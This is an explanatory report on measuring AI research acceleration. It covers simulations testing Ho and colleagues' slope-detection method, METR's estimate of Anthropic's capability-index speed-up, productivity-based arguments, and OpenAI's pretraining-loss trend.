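Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. In a typical setup, they created 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, tested each model on a quarter of the benchmarks, and made capabilities rise faster from a chosen date. They then fitted the index to the simulated scores and looked for a bend in the trend of the best models. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. When noise increased eightfold, detection took about four times as long on average.

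The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated progress never accelerated, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed. Even if the method detected every doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%. If it detected 90% of doublings, the absence of an alarm would lower the chance to about 4%. This supports Anthropic's decision to use the slope mainly to rule out acceleration.

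But the simulated conditions are easier than real ones. The simulations generate every score from a single capability number, so they can't show what happens when models improve at some tasks faster than at others. In the simulations, benchmark difficulty rises steadily regardless of what the models can do, whereas people design real benchmarks in response to the latest models. The simulated frontier also draws on about 60 models a year from the whole field, while Anthropic's trend line up to Opus 4.6 had eight points.

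A steady slope can also be misleading. If growth in computing power slows or good ideas become harder to find, AI could take over much of the research while progress continues at its old pace. The rate of progress wouldn't have doubled, so the threshold wouldn't be met, even though the feedback loop would already be running.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

Six more months of releases allowed a better test. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

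The case for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than it was in April, but the data don't show whether the ratio is above 2. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, instead describes the same points as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump from a larger model happens once, so it shouldn't count towards a lasting change of pace, though dprkay accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit the data.

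When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. A company that adopts its rivals' methods late can speed up a great deal even if the field as a whole does not.

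### From acceleration to AI as the cause

Progress has roughly doubled in speed before, for reasons other than AI-driven research. Ho and colleagues ran their method on real data and found that the slope rose 1.95-fold in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI finds that the public index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, trains reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still weak in 2024, so few people attributed that acceleration to AI doing the research. nostalgebraist asks why the later bend in Anthropic's curve shouldn't have the same explanation.

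Anthropic gave four reasons in April for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace:

- It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that AI had given them little help.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as working without AI, which Anthropic calculated would less than double overall progress.
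- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details of the advances confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The point about timing is correct, but it also limits the slope's usefulness as a warning, because by the time a bend is clear, the models that caused it have been in use for months. Anthropic based its overall conclusion mostly on daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

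The argument from productivity depends on how much faster research goes when researchers do. Suppose half of AI progress comes from growing computing power and half from better methods. If AI multiplies researchers' output by L and computing power keeps growing as before, then

overall speed-up = 0.5 + 0.5 × L^a.

The exponent a is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labour and computing power for experiments as similarly important, which makes a about 0.5. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain its staff reported. An exponent of 0.3 would produce that result in this formula.

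| Productivity gain (L) | Overall speed-up if a = 0.5 | Overall speed-up if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

A fourfold gain gives a speed-up well below 2 with either exponent, which supports Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview. But Cotra reports that staff now informally estimate a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. Whether that is enough to cross the threshold depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured well, and on whether staff can judge their own productivity. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey by Anthropic for its framing and small sample, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

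METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR discloses this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

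Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. As Cotra paraphrases the July version of the policy, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to show than that AI is the cause. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

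### Pretraining loss as another single measure

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the next piece of text).

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the same measure expressed as e^loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models on perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity doesn't require a fit to benchmark scores, and it still distinguishes between models after they have mastered ordinary tests.

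OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses these data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's research did not necessarily become seven times as fast. gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem early in 2026, and then released two years of ordinary improvements almost at once. A delay like this exaggerates the ratio because it flattens the earlier slope and steepens the later one. Between late 2022 and November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.19, or just under 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average.

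Changes in training data are a further problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) decided against using loss on a fixed dataset to compare models trained on different data. They used benchmarks instead and found that, in small models, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code resembling its own, the fall in their loss on the sample would overstate the improvement in their general ability.

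Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and considers loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. A company under such a limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without changing their loss.

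### When agreement between measures counts as confirmation

Two measures can confirm each other only if they are unlikely to share the same mistakes. AECI and the public Epoch index share a method and many scores, so they can't confirm each other. METR's time horizon is more independent of the Epoch index because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Epoch AI finds that both sped up in 2024, with the index's growth rate rising 90% in April and the time horizon's rising 40% in October. The acceleration is therefore less likely to be a product of how Epoch AI fits its index. This agreement does little to identify the cause, because both measures cover many of the same models and test the checkable work that reinforcement learning improves most.

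Loss is the most independent of these measures, and it doesn't match the index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that proposes an explanation for why OpenAI's loss has departed from its trend while the Epoch index hasn't. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. If so, a model with better pretraining may have only a small lead on benchmarks over an older one that makes better use of long reasoning. METR presents this as a possibility and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

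The bends in Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss may not both be signs of AI-driven research, even though they began within months of each other. They come from different companies, and each has its own rival explanation. Future releases should help show which explanations are right. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If Anthropic adopted reasoning training late, its index should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI progress is speeding up further AI research, the slopes should keep getting steeper, unless computing power or a shortage of good ideas limits them.
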